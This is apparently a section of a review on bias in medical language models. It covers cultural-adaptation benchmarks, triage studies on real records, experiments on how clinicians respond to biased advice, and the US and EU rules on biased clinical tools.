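In *CCBENCH*, Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues (2026) compared prompts using simulated patients. They created ten personas for each of six cultures: Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese. They randomly set each persona to accept (+1) or reject (−1) each of its culture's values. Each custom, such as deferring to elders, depends on one or more of those values. A persona follows the custom if its average score on those values is positive, avoids it if the average is negative, and is neutral if the average is zero.

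The personas reveal these preferences indirectly over 18 earlier conversations. The model then answers 52 real questions from health forums for each persona. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the percentage of followed customs that the answers accommodated. The second is the percentage of avoided customs where the answers respected the persona's choice. The table omits a fifth model, Qwen 3.5, because it often failed to answer.

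| What the model received | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 90B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.5 / 47.3 | 2.1 / 38.2 | 2.3 / 38.2 | 1.8 / 39.7 |
| Earlier conversations | 6.5 / 51.7 | 4.9 / 45.3 | 4.4 / 46.0 | 2.6 / 37.9 |
| Conversations and an instruction to look for cultural cues | 10.3 / 52.5 | 10.5 / 46.9 | 5.1 / 46.4 | 3.8 / 39.0 |
| Preferences stated outright | 22.2 / 50.9 | 26.7 / 39.4 | 23.7 / 27.7 | 14.5 / 25.5 |

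Telling models to look for cultural cues raised scores by only one to six points. The higher second figures are less impressive than they look, because models scored nearly as well when told nothing about the persona. For example, an ordinary answer that never mentions elders already suits someone who doesn't defer to them.

The low initial figures may exaggerate the problem, because an answer loses marks for not accommodating a custom even if a sensible doctor would not have mentioned that custom in reply to the question. GPT-5.2 also played the assistant in the earlier conversations, wrote the marking checklists and graded the answers, including its own. On a sample of 50 answers, its grades agreed with one human annotator's 64% of the time and with another's 62% of the time. No patients from the six cultures judged the advice.

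An anti-bias instruction that works in English may need separate testing in other languages. *Discrimination by LLMs* (Huijzer and Chen, 2025) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch on decisions such as loans and visas. The best instruction reduced the gap between the most and least favoured groups by an average of 27%. In English, every instruction reduced GPT-4o's bias, but the study does not report the same result for Dutch.

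### Supplying local guidelines

Naming a country helps only if the model has already learned that country's guidelines. Bui and colleagues cite a study in which ChatGPT could not reliably give the right colorectal cancer screening advice for each country. Retrieval-augmented generation avoids relying on the model's memory by searching a collection of documents for relevant passages and adding them to the prompt.

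Lewis, Thio and colleagues (2025), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Clinical Evidence*, built such a system for the guidelines of NICE, the UK body that sets clinical guidance. *MDIA* (2026) reports that a system of this kind scored 99.5% for faithfulness, which measures how closely answers keep to the retrieved text, and reduced unsafe responses by 67%. *Clean & Clear* (2025) describes a chatbot restricted to the guidelines of one London hospital. These local guidelines also list whom a doctor should phone, which a national guideline cannot do.

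There is less evidence from outside rich countries. *Artificial intelligence-driven clinical guideline recommendations in maternal care* used Colombian guidelines. One physician wrote ten questions with reference answers and judged the models' responses. GPT-3.5 was the most accurate, scoring 0.90, or about nine of the ten questions. All the models had the guidelines, so the comparison does not show how much the guidelines improved the answers.

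A better test would ask each question with the patient's own national guideline, with another country's guideline and with no guideline. If the model followed whichever guideline it received, this would show that retrieval was determining its answers. No search program can make up for gaps in the guidelines themselves, which rarely cover what a family eats or who in it makes decisions.

### Training on local material

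Medical fine-tuning generally does not close the language gap. The three medical models in *HealMed* lost 13.6 to 20.8 points in Thai, Swahili and Zulu, more than any of the commercial models. In *AfriMed-QA*, medical models did worse than general models of similar size.

Training in the patients' language looks more promising. Mwaniki and colleagues cite an experiment in eight African languages in which targeted fine-tuning and culturally relevant adjustments significantly improved a model's performance. Developers would still need to check for bias in each language, because the Cross-Care study found that a model's associations between diseases and groups changed with the language of the sentence.

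Data for such training is becoming available. Rutunda and colleagues have 5,609 questions from Rwandan health workers, in both Kinyarwanda and English, with answers from local clinicians. They suggest that others could collect similar data at reasonable cost. However, training on the clinicians' answers could make models worse, because evaluators rated those answers below the models' and marked them down for leaving out important information.

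### Translation for a particular community

*AI-driven translations for kidney transplant equity in Hispanic populations* (Garcia Valencia, Thongprayoon and colleagues, 2024) describes an early attempt at culturally adapted translation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 translated 54 common questions about kidney transplants into Spanish for Hispanic readers. Linguistic accuracy averaged 4.89 out of 5 for GPT-3.5 and 4.94 for GPT-4. Each model averaged 4.96 for cultural sensitivity, with full marks on all but two questions.

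The judges were two Spanish-speaking kidney specialists of Mexican heritage, so members of the community did assess the result. But both had co-written the study, and one reviewed the other's scores instead of scoring independently. No patients took part. The study also didn't include a plain translation for comparison, so it can't show that the cultural tailoring changed anything. Omar and colleagues say the models outperformed human translators in this study, but it included no human translations. *Advancing health equity* later covered information for living kidney donors, again with Spanish-speaking kidney specialists as judges.

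*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared AI with professional translators on 148 sections of real hospital discharge instructions. The AI was no worse than the professionals in Spanish on some measures, within a set margin, but it was consistently worse in Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali.

### Stereotypes and stated preferences

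Critics object that cultural prompts replace one stereotype with another. A model that once treated every patient as a typical American might now treat every Vietnamese patient as typically Vietnamese. The extra detail can also shift its answers away from the illness.

In *Counterfactual Cultural Cues Reduce Medical QA Accuracy in LLMs*, Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri (2026) added details about Indigenous Canadian, Middle Eastern Muslim and Southeast Asian patients to 150 US medical exam questions and tested five models on them. The details were the patient's identity, a cultural setting such as symptoms that began during evening prayer at a mosque, or both. A clinician confirmed that the right answers stayed the same. When the questions included both, the models' accuracy fell by 3.1 to 6.7 percentage points. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 92.7% to an average of 86.4%.

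Naming the patient's group alone lowered accuracy by less than one point in four of the five models, compared with adding a neutral sentence about hospital registration. The reported p-values, below 10⁻¹⁴, are impossible for such small differences across 150 questions. With identity alone, GPT-5.2 answered 139 questions correctly in the original version and 135, 135 and 137 in the three cultural versions, and the lowest p-value possible with those totals is about 0.02. The confidence intervals are more believable and show a significant loss for two models, DeepSeek-R1 and the small version of MedGemma, when identity and setting appear together.

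The usual reply to the stereotyping objection is to ask patients what they want. A group label gives only a rough indication of whether someone fasts, avoids certain foods or wants a relative present, but the patient can say. Asking can also reveal needs that a label doesn't cover. Bui and colleagues describe workshops in Latin America where citizens and health professionals said that culture is linked to money, distance and infrastructure. A model's guess about what a group thinks can't replace asking the patient. When Bui and colleagues had models answer their survey as medical professionals, 84% of the responses favoured the same answer in every language, compared with 54% of the real professionals.

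The *CCBENCH* results partly support asking about preferences. Stating preferences worked far better than leaving the model to infer them from earlier conversations, but even the best model accommodated only about a quarter of the customs that personas followed. The models also became worse at respecting what personas wanted to avoid. DeepSeek-R1's score on this fell from 46.0% with the earlier conversations to 27.7% with stated preferences, even though the prompt specified which customs the persona rejected. This may be because mentioning a custom draws a model's attention to it.

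A hospital could reduce both risks by giving the model only the preferences a patient actually holds, and only after the diagnosis, when it drafts the treatment plan. The model could then schedule tablets around a patient's evening prayer without that information affecting the diagnosis. None of these studies tested this approach.

### Languages and groups without a tested correction

The largest measured losses are in Zulu and Swahili. No study appears to have tested a method for correcting medical answers in these languages, or in Yoruba or Kinyarwanda, by having patients or local clinicians judge the results. Researchers have shown that AI translations of hospital instructions into Somali and Vietnamese are worse than professional ones, but have not tested a way to improve them.

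Indigenous peoples are also largely missing from this research. Haji Mohammad Rezaei and Shakeri measured a loss of accuracy for Indigenous Canadian patients but did not test a remedy. Yogarajan and colleagues found that debiasing research in general concentrates on the United States and Europe, and they call for work on Māori and Pacific peoples in New Zealand. The closest thing to a study of correcting medical bias for Māori patients is *CCBENCH*, which includes simulated Māori personas. There seems to be nothing comparable for Pacific peoples. Afghan, Burmese and Nepali patients are also represented only by simulations, and Afghan personas got some of the least suitable advice.

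Researchers who have tried a correction have judged the text of the models' answers, not what happened to patients. Bui and colleagues found no study of whether people make better decisions with a model that adapts to local practice or one that gives everyone the same advice.

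## Evidence from patient records, clinicians and deployed systems

A model's advice usually affects a patient only after the model has worked from a real record and a clinician has acted on the advice. There is much less evidence about these steps than about how models respond to written cases, and most of it concerns bias itself rather than ways to correct it.

### Two patients who looked equally sick

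*Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization* (2026), by Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center, is the study that comes closest to measuring harm. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes the design. The researchers took records from the emergency departments at Stanford Medicine and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston, and paired patients who seemed about equally ill when they arrived. Only one patient in each pair later got worse. Three open models had to predict which patient would get worse and decide whom to see first.

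Given only neutral clinical information, all three models picked the right patient much more often than chance. The researchers then added one detail to the summary of the patient who later worsened and asked again. Alexander (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* that they tried 18 kinds of detail in 221,556 comparisons. Describing the patient as a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harm in every model and at both hospitals, moving the model's choice away from the sicker patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons, depending on the model and hospital. A history of psychiatric emergencies did so in up to 9.5%. Young and Matthews list homelessness, substance use and age among the other details that caused harmful reordering. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

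The two percentages are the highest among several models and hospitals, so the typical effect is smaller. They also count changes in one direction only, so they include some random switches. The net number of harmful switches would be a fairer measure of a detail's effect.

The null result for race is more informative than most because the study was large. If the comparisons were spread evenly, each detail had about 2,000 for each model at each hospital. If a detail changed 10% of choices, a test of that size could reliably detect a net shift as small as about two percentage points. The smallest detectable shift would be somewhat larger if the same patients appeared in many pairs.

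Jarrett and colleagues also compared neutral with stigmatizing wording. The stigmatizing version did more harm every time, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. But the published examples differ in more than tone. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today". The second patient has a higher risk of overdose and infection, and arguably should be seen sooner. The other pair contrasts "established patient with multiple chronic conditions" with "17 visits in the past 12 months", which are two different facts. The models' response to the heroin example is alarming because they moved a patient down the queue when the note described an added danger, but it doesn't show how much rewording a note would help if the facts stayed the same.

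### Why outcomes are a stronger yardstick

A counterfactual test can show that a model's answer changed, but not which answer was right. Triage studies often treat the nurse's original rating as the right answer. If nurses underrate the urgency of frequent visitors, a model that copies their ratings scores perfectly. Whether a patient deteriorated an hour later depends far less on the staff's first impression of that patient.

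Patient outcomes also show which changes in the model's choice are harmful. Suppose a detail changes the choice in 10 of 100 pairs, a flip rate of 10%. If five changes favour the patient who later worsened and five favour the one who stayed well, the model is unstable but no less accurate. If one change favours the patient who later worsened and nine favour the other, the flip rate is the same, but eight more patients who later worsened wait behind someone who stayed well.

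Outcomes can also mislead, partly because treatment affects them. A patient may have stayed well because the nurse rushed them into a bed, and the record would then make the nurse's decision look like a mistake. Some signs of deterioration, such as transfers to intensive care, are also clinical decisions. If doctors are slower to transfer one group, counting transfers would understate how ill that group was, much as healthcare spending understated the needs of Black patients in the cost algorithm.

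Another limit of the UT Southwestern study is that its outcomes come from patients who may never have made the 17 visits added to their records. The study can therefore show that the label outweighs other signs of illness in the record, but not whether real frequent visitors deteriorate less often than other patients who look as sick. If they do, their lower rate of deterioration could justify some reduction in priority. Comparing real patients with and without a history of frequent visits would answer that question. Adding the label to the healthier patient in each pair would also help, by showing how often ranking labelled patients lower puts the sicker patient first.

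The study did not test a correction, but its results can help in choosing one. An instruction to ignore race would have done little for the patients these models put at risk. Removing visit counts from the summary might help more. Removing psychiatric history or drug use is riskier because both can matter to the diagnosis.

### Real records with new identities

Lee, Shang and colleagues (*From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, 2026) also used real emergency records, from the public part of a Boston hospital's database. They wrote 12 versions of each of 190 patients' records, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial groups, for a total of 2,280. Seven models rated the urgency of each version from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

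The differences mostly favoured minority patients. GPT-4o mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average rating of 2.38 and white men 3.05, so the women would be seen sooner. Lee and colleagues state that white men were the least preferred group in all seven models, but their table shows this in only three, including one where white men tie with Asian men. Black men came last in Gemini 2.0 Flash and American Indian patients came last in GPT-4o, so the direction of the bias is less consistent than the paper's text suggests.

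The size of the differences is also uncertain. An average rating over 190 patients must be a whole number divided by 190, as the averages for Llama, Gemini and o3-mini are. The averages for GPT-4o mini instead fit 65 patients, and those for GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet fit 44, 60 and 42 respectively. These four models also have the largest differences. Their averages may cover only the patients whose ratings changed with their identity, in which case the gap of 0.66 for GPT-4o mini would be about 0.23 over all 190 patients.

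This affects the study's one possible correction, step-by-step reasoning. With it, the widest gap in GPT-4o mini fell from 0.66 to 0.22, and Lee and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps models ignore irrelevant identity information. But the averages for that prompt are consistent with a count of 129 patients. If they again cover only patients whose ratings changed, reasoning roughly doubled the number of such patients, and the gap over all 190 fell only from 0.23 to 0.15. A rise in changed ratings would agree with *EQUITRIAGE*, where step-by-step reasoning made most models' ratings flip far more often.

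The most accurate method in the study was adding similar past cases to the prompt, which resembles the case-based prompting tested in intensive care. With 40 such cases, GPT-4o rated 14.3% of patients in a larger set of Boston records as less urgent than the nurses had, down from 31.8%. It rated 18.4% as more urgent, up from 11.4%. Lee and colleagues tested for bias only with the plain and reasoning prompts, so the effect of past cases on the gaps between groups is unknown. The examples may also pass on biases from the nurses' past decisions.

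The racial differences that Lee and colleagues found and the UT Southwestern result could both be true, although they seem to conflict. The models and tasks were different, and Jarrett and colleagues looked for details that moved a sick patient down the queue. If a model gives Black patients extra priority, adding "Black" to the sicker patient's record makes the model more likely to choose that patient, which would not register as harm in their test. The harm would be to the patient without the label, and would appear only if the researchers added the label to the healthier patient's record.

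Other tests on real records also disagree. The pain study of 40 hospital cases that Young and Matthews cite found no effect of race or sex in GPT-4 or Gemini. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* reports that GPT-4o's recommendations shifted in 90% of tests when researchers altered demographic labels in case reports from the same hospital database. That study's main method makes a model choose between groups, which can turn a slight preference into a consistent one, so the way a question is asked can affect results even when the records are real.

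### What clinicians do with the advice

In most hospitals, a clinician stands between the model and the patient. If clinicians caught biased advice, a biased model would do little damage.

In the trial by Goh and colleagues, physicians changed their decisions in response to GPT-4's advice, which raised their accuracy by 18 points whether the patient with chest pain was a white man or a Black woman. Before seeing the advice, only 12% of physicians in each group chose to refer the patient to the emergency department, while 62% chose a stress test within days and 26% chose to see the patient again in a week. Because both groups answered this question alike, the 16-point gap in accuracy between them seems to have come from the other three questions, on risk and treatment.

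The trial could not rule out a moderate effect on bias. Each group had 25 physicians, and the test for a difference in improvement between the groups gave p = 0.88. If the standard deviation of physicians' gains was about one question, the confidence interval for that difference would extend about 14 percentage points in each direction. The advice could therefore have nearly doubled the gap or nearly closed it without the researchers detecting the change.

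GPT-4 also had an advantage unrelated to identity. It could not process images at the time, so the researchers described the ECG in words, including the subtle abnormality that some physicians had missed in the tracing. Goh and colleagues think this made little difference, because the patient would have been at moderate risk on a standard score either way. In ordinary use, though, a model's advice depends on what the doctor types, which won't include findings the doctor has overlooked.

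Doctors also follow bad advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. For one of the two groups, the researchers had planted serious errors in GPT-4o's suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted the model, and the group given the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. All participants had completed a 20-hour course on AI, so the training did not fully protect them, but without an untrained group the trial can't show whether it helped.

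### How wording changes the influence of biased advice

In an earlier experiment, Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested biased advice directly (*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*). In 2021, they recruited 438 clinicians and 516 other people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police. Participants were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly assigned the man's race and religion.

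One group received no advice. The other four received advice from either a biased or an unbiased language model. The advice was either prescriptive, recommending that the participant call the police, or descriptive, noting only that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence. To make the biased version, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on 2,000 short sentences until it suggested calling the police much more often for Black and Muslim men.

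The table gives the results for clinicians. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference.

| Advice | Odds of calling the police, Black vs white man | Muslim vs religion not mentioned | Odds of calling the police when the model suggested or flagged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
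| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Clinicians showed no detectable bias without advice, but when given biased recommendations they called the police significantly more often for Black and Muslim men. The odds ratio for Black men was 1.54, so if clinicians would call the police for 20% of white men, they would call for about 28% of Black men. Participants who were not clinicians reacted in much the same way, so clinical experience gave little protection against biased advice.

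Biased flags produced no significant disparity, but for Black men the difference between 1.54 and 1.12 could be due to chance. The last column gives firmer evidence that clinicians followed a biased recommendation but not a biased flag, because the difference there is far too large to explain easily by chance.

A hospital could correct for bias by having its model flag a risk instead of recommending an action. This requires no access to the model and no knowledge of which groups the bias affects. But clinicians are also less likely to follow good advice when it comes as a flag. Their odds of following an unbiased suggestion fell from 2.74 to 1.57. In the chest-pain case, where the doctors' first answers were mostly wrong, a flag might have helped fewer patients than a clear recommendation to refer.

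The experiment's conditions also differ from those in today's hospitals. Its participants answered an online survey about a decision that is only partly medical, and they saw a single line of advice. Current models give fluent reasons with their recommendations, and nobody has shown that the difference between flags and recommendations persists when both come with a persuasive explanation.

### Why a fairer model need not give fairer decisions

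A short calculation shows how a gap can persist after a correction has worked. For one group of patients, let d be the share of cases the doctor gets right alone and m the share in which the model's advice is right. Let a be the share of correct suggestions that a mistaken doctor accepts. If the two make their errors independently, and the doctor never gives up a right answer for a wrong one, then

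final accuracy = d + (1 − d) × m × a

Suppose doctors working alone are right 60% of the time for both men and women, and a model is right 80% of the time for men and 60% for women. When the model is right and the doctor is wrong, doctors accept its suggestion 90% of the time for men but only 60% for women, perhaps because "refer to the emergency department" seems excessive for a woman who looks well. With the model's help, doctors are right 89% of the time for men and 74% for women. Raising the model's accuracy for women to 80% closes its 20-point gap, but doctors' accuracy for women rises only to 79%, so the gap in their decisions narrows from 14 points to 10.

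In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) asked 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin. The doctors then saw a suggestion from an image-classification model that was right 47% of the time, with similar accuracy across skin tones.

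With the suggestions, primary care doctors put the right disease first in 22% of cases of the eight main diseases, up from 13%. But their accuracy gap between light and dark skin widened by five percentage points. The study's regression implies that they gained about eight points on light skin and three on dark. The gap did not widen significantly among dermatologists. To explain this, the researchers propose that a suggestion makes doctors consider a new possibility, and that generalists know less about what they can rule out on dark skin.

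No group lost accuracy in this experiment, so a hospital might reasonably keep the tool despite the wider gap. Still, auditing a model can't replace testing the people who use it. A photograph is also a different kind of cue from a written label, and no similar experiment appears to exist for a language model before and after a bias correction.

Small design choices can affect doctors' decisions as much as the model does. Groh and colleagues reversed the order of three buttons, putting the option to adopt the suggestion as the leading diagnosis last. Doctors then chose that option nine percentage points less often, and their accuracy with the tool was 7 to 12 percentage points lower than with the original order. If a hospital changed its screen layout while correcting a model, it would not know which change had affected its doctors' decisions.

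### Tools in live use

Some evidence now comes from tools that patients and nurses use. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) summarizes an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues of an AI triage tool in a working emergency department. With the tool, nurses more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. To show that the tool also made triage fairer, the evaluation would need to report these results separately for each group of patients.

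OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot for consumers, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions. The chatbot gave advice that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies, including diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication. According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), race and gender had no significant effect on its advice.

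Equal treatment does patients little good if the product misses half of all emergencies. The same test suggests how unequal results could arise without any response to race or sex. When the case included someone playing down the symptoms, the odds of less urgent advice were 11.7 times as high, which would raise a 20% chance of such advice to about 75%. If people in some groups are more likely to say that their chest pain is no big deal, as the patient does in Centola and colleagues' films, they will get worse advice even from a chatbot that ignores their identity. The test used invented cases on a live product, so it doesn't show what happened to its actual users.

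Beyond such studies, there is almost no evidence. No published monitoring of a deployed medical language model appears to report errors or outcomes by patient group. No study appears to have compared a bias-corrected model with an uncorrected version in live use. There also seems to be no documented case in which demographic bias in a medical language model injured a particular patient.

The absence of documented harm is weak evidence of safety, because a patient gets one answer and neither the patient nor the doctor learns what the model would have advised for someone else. Harm of this kind becomes visible only when somebody compares large groups, and it can be a long time before anyone does. The cost-based algorithm was already in wide use when outside researchers examined it. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* (Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, 2026) describes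 a widely deployed program for predicting sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) that performed poorly at its standard alert settings. Hospitals using such tools had carried out risk assessments and obtained ethics approvals.

Monitoring by group is also slow. Suppose a model misses 10% of emergencies in one group and 15% in another. Reliably detecting that difference takes about 690 emergencies in each group. A hospital that sees 200 a year from the smaller group would need more than three years, and its supplier will probably have replaced the model several times by then. Hospitals would have to pool their records to get an answer in time, and testing a correction would take even more patients.

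### What the law requires

In the US, Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers anything from a paper flowchart to a language model. Since May 2025, the rule has required hospitals to make reasonable efforts both to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each of these tools.

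The first duty suits a formula with a race term better than a language model. Almost every clinical note gives the patient's age and sex, so the rule covers nearly any model that processes notes, and identifying such a model does little to show where the risk lies. The list also omits frequent visits and homelessness, two of the details that did harm in the UT Southwestern study, though psychiatric history and addiction may count as disabilities in some cases.

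KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a 2026 final rule under which HHS will no longer treat disparate impact as discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination by race, colour and national origin in federally funded programmes. A practice has a disparate impact when it is neutral on its face but hurts one group more than another. Bias in a language model usually takes this form, because no one intends it. Section 1557 borrows its ban on racial discrimination from Title VI, so the change could weaken enforcement against biased tools even where the duties in the 2024 rule formally remain.

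The other change affects what hospitals can find out about the tools they buy. Since 2025, a federal certification programme for health record software has required developers to disclose details of their predictive tools, including how they tested them for fairness. In December 2025, HHS proposed dropping this requirement as part of a broad deregulation. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that the final version, issued in October 2026, removed 14 certification criteria and revised seven. Landi (2026) adds in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* that it made much smaller cuts than HHS had originally planned. A hospital that relies on these disclosures should check whether its supplier still has to make them.

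The European Union puts the main duty on developers. Article 10 of its AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to examine the data used for training, validation and testing for biases that could harm people's health or lead to discrimination. The developer must also take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. High-risk systems include emergency triage tools and many AI medical devices. A general chatbot not offered for medical use can fall outside the category, even if doctors use it every day.

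The original timetable applied these rules to triage tools from August 2026 and to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so developers need to check which dates now apply. Another EU law, the European Health Data Space, may make bias easier to study. According to Tzortzatou Nanopoulou, it will open most categories of electronic health records to research and other secondary uses from March 2029.

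Neither the US rule nor Article 10 requires proof that a correction works, such as a test of the gap between patient groups with and without it. A US hospital must make reasonable efforts, and could cite an instruction in the prompt as one without having measured its effect. A European developer must take appropriate measures on its data, but data that look balanced can still produce a model that treats patients differently, and Article 10 does not cover what doctors do with the model's advice.
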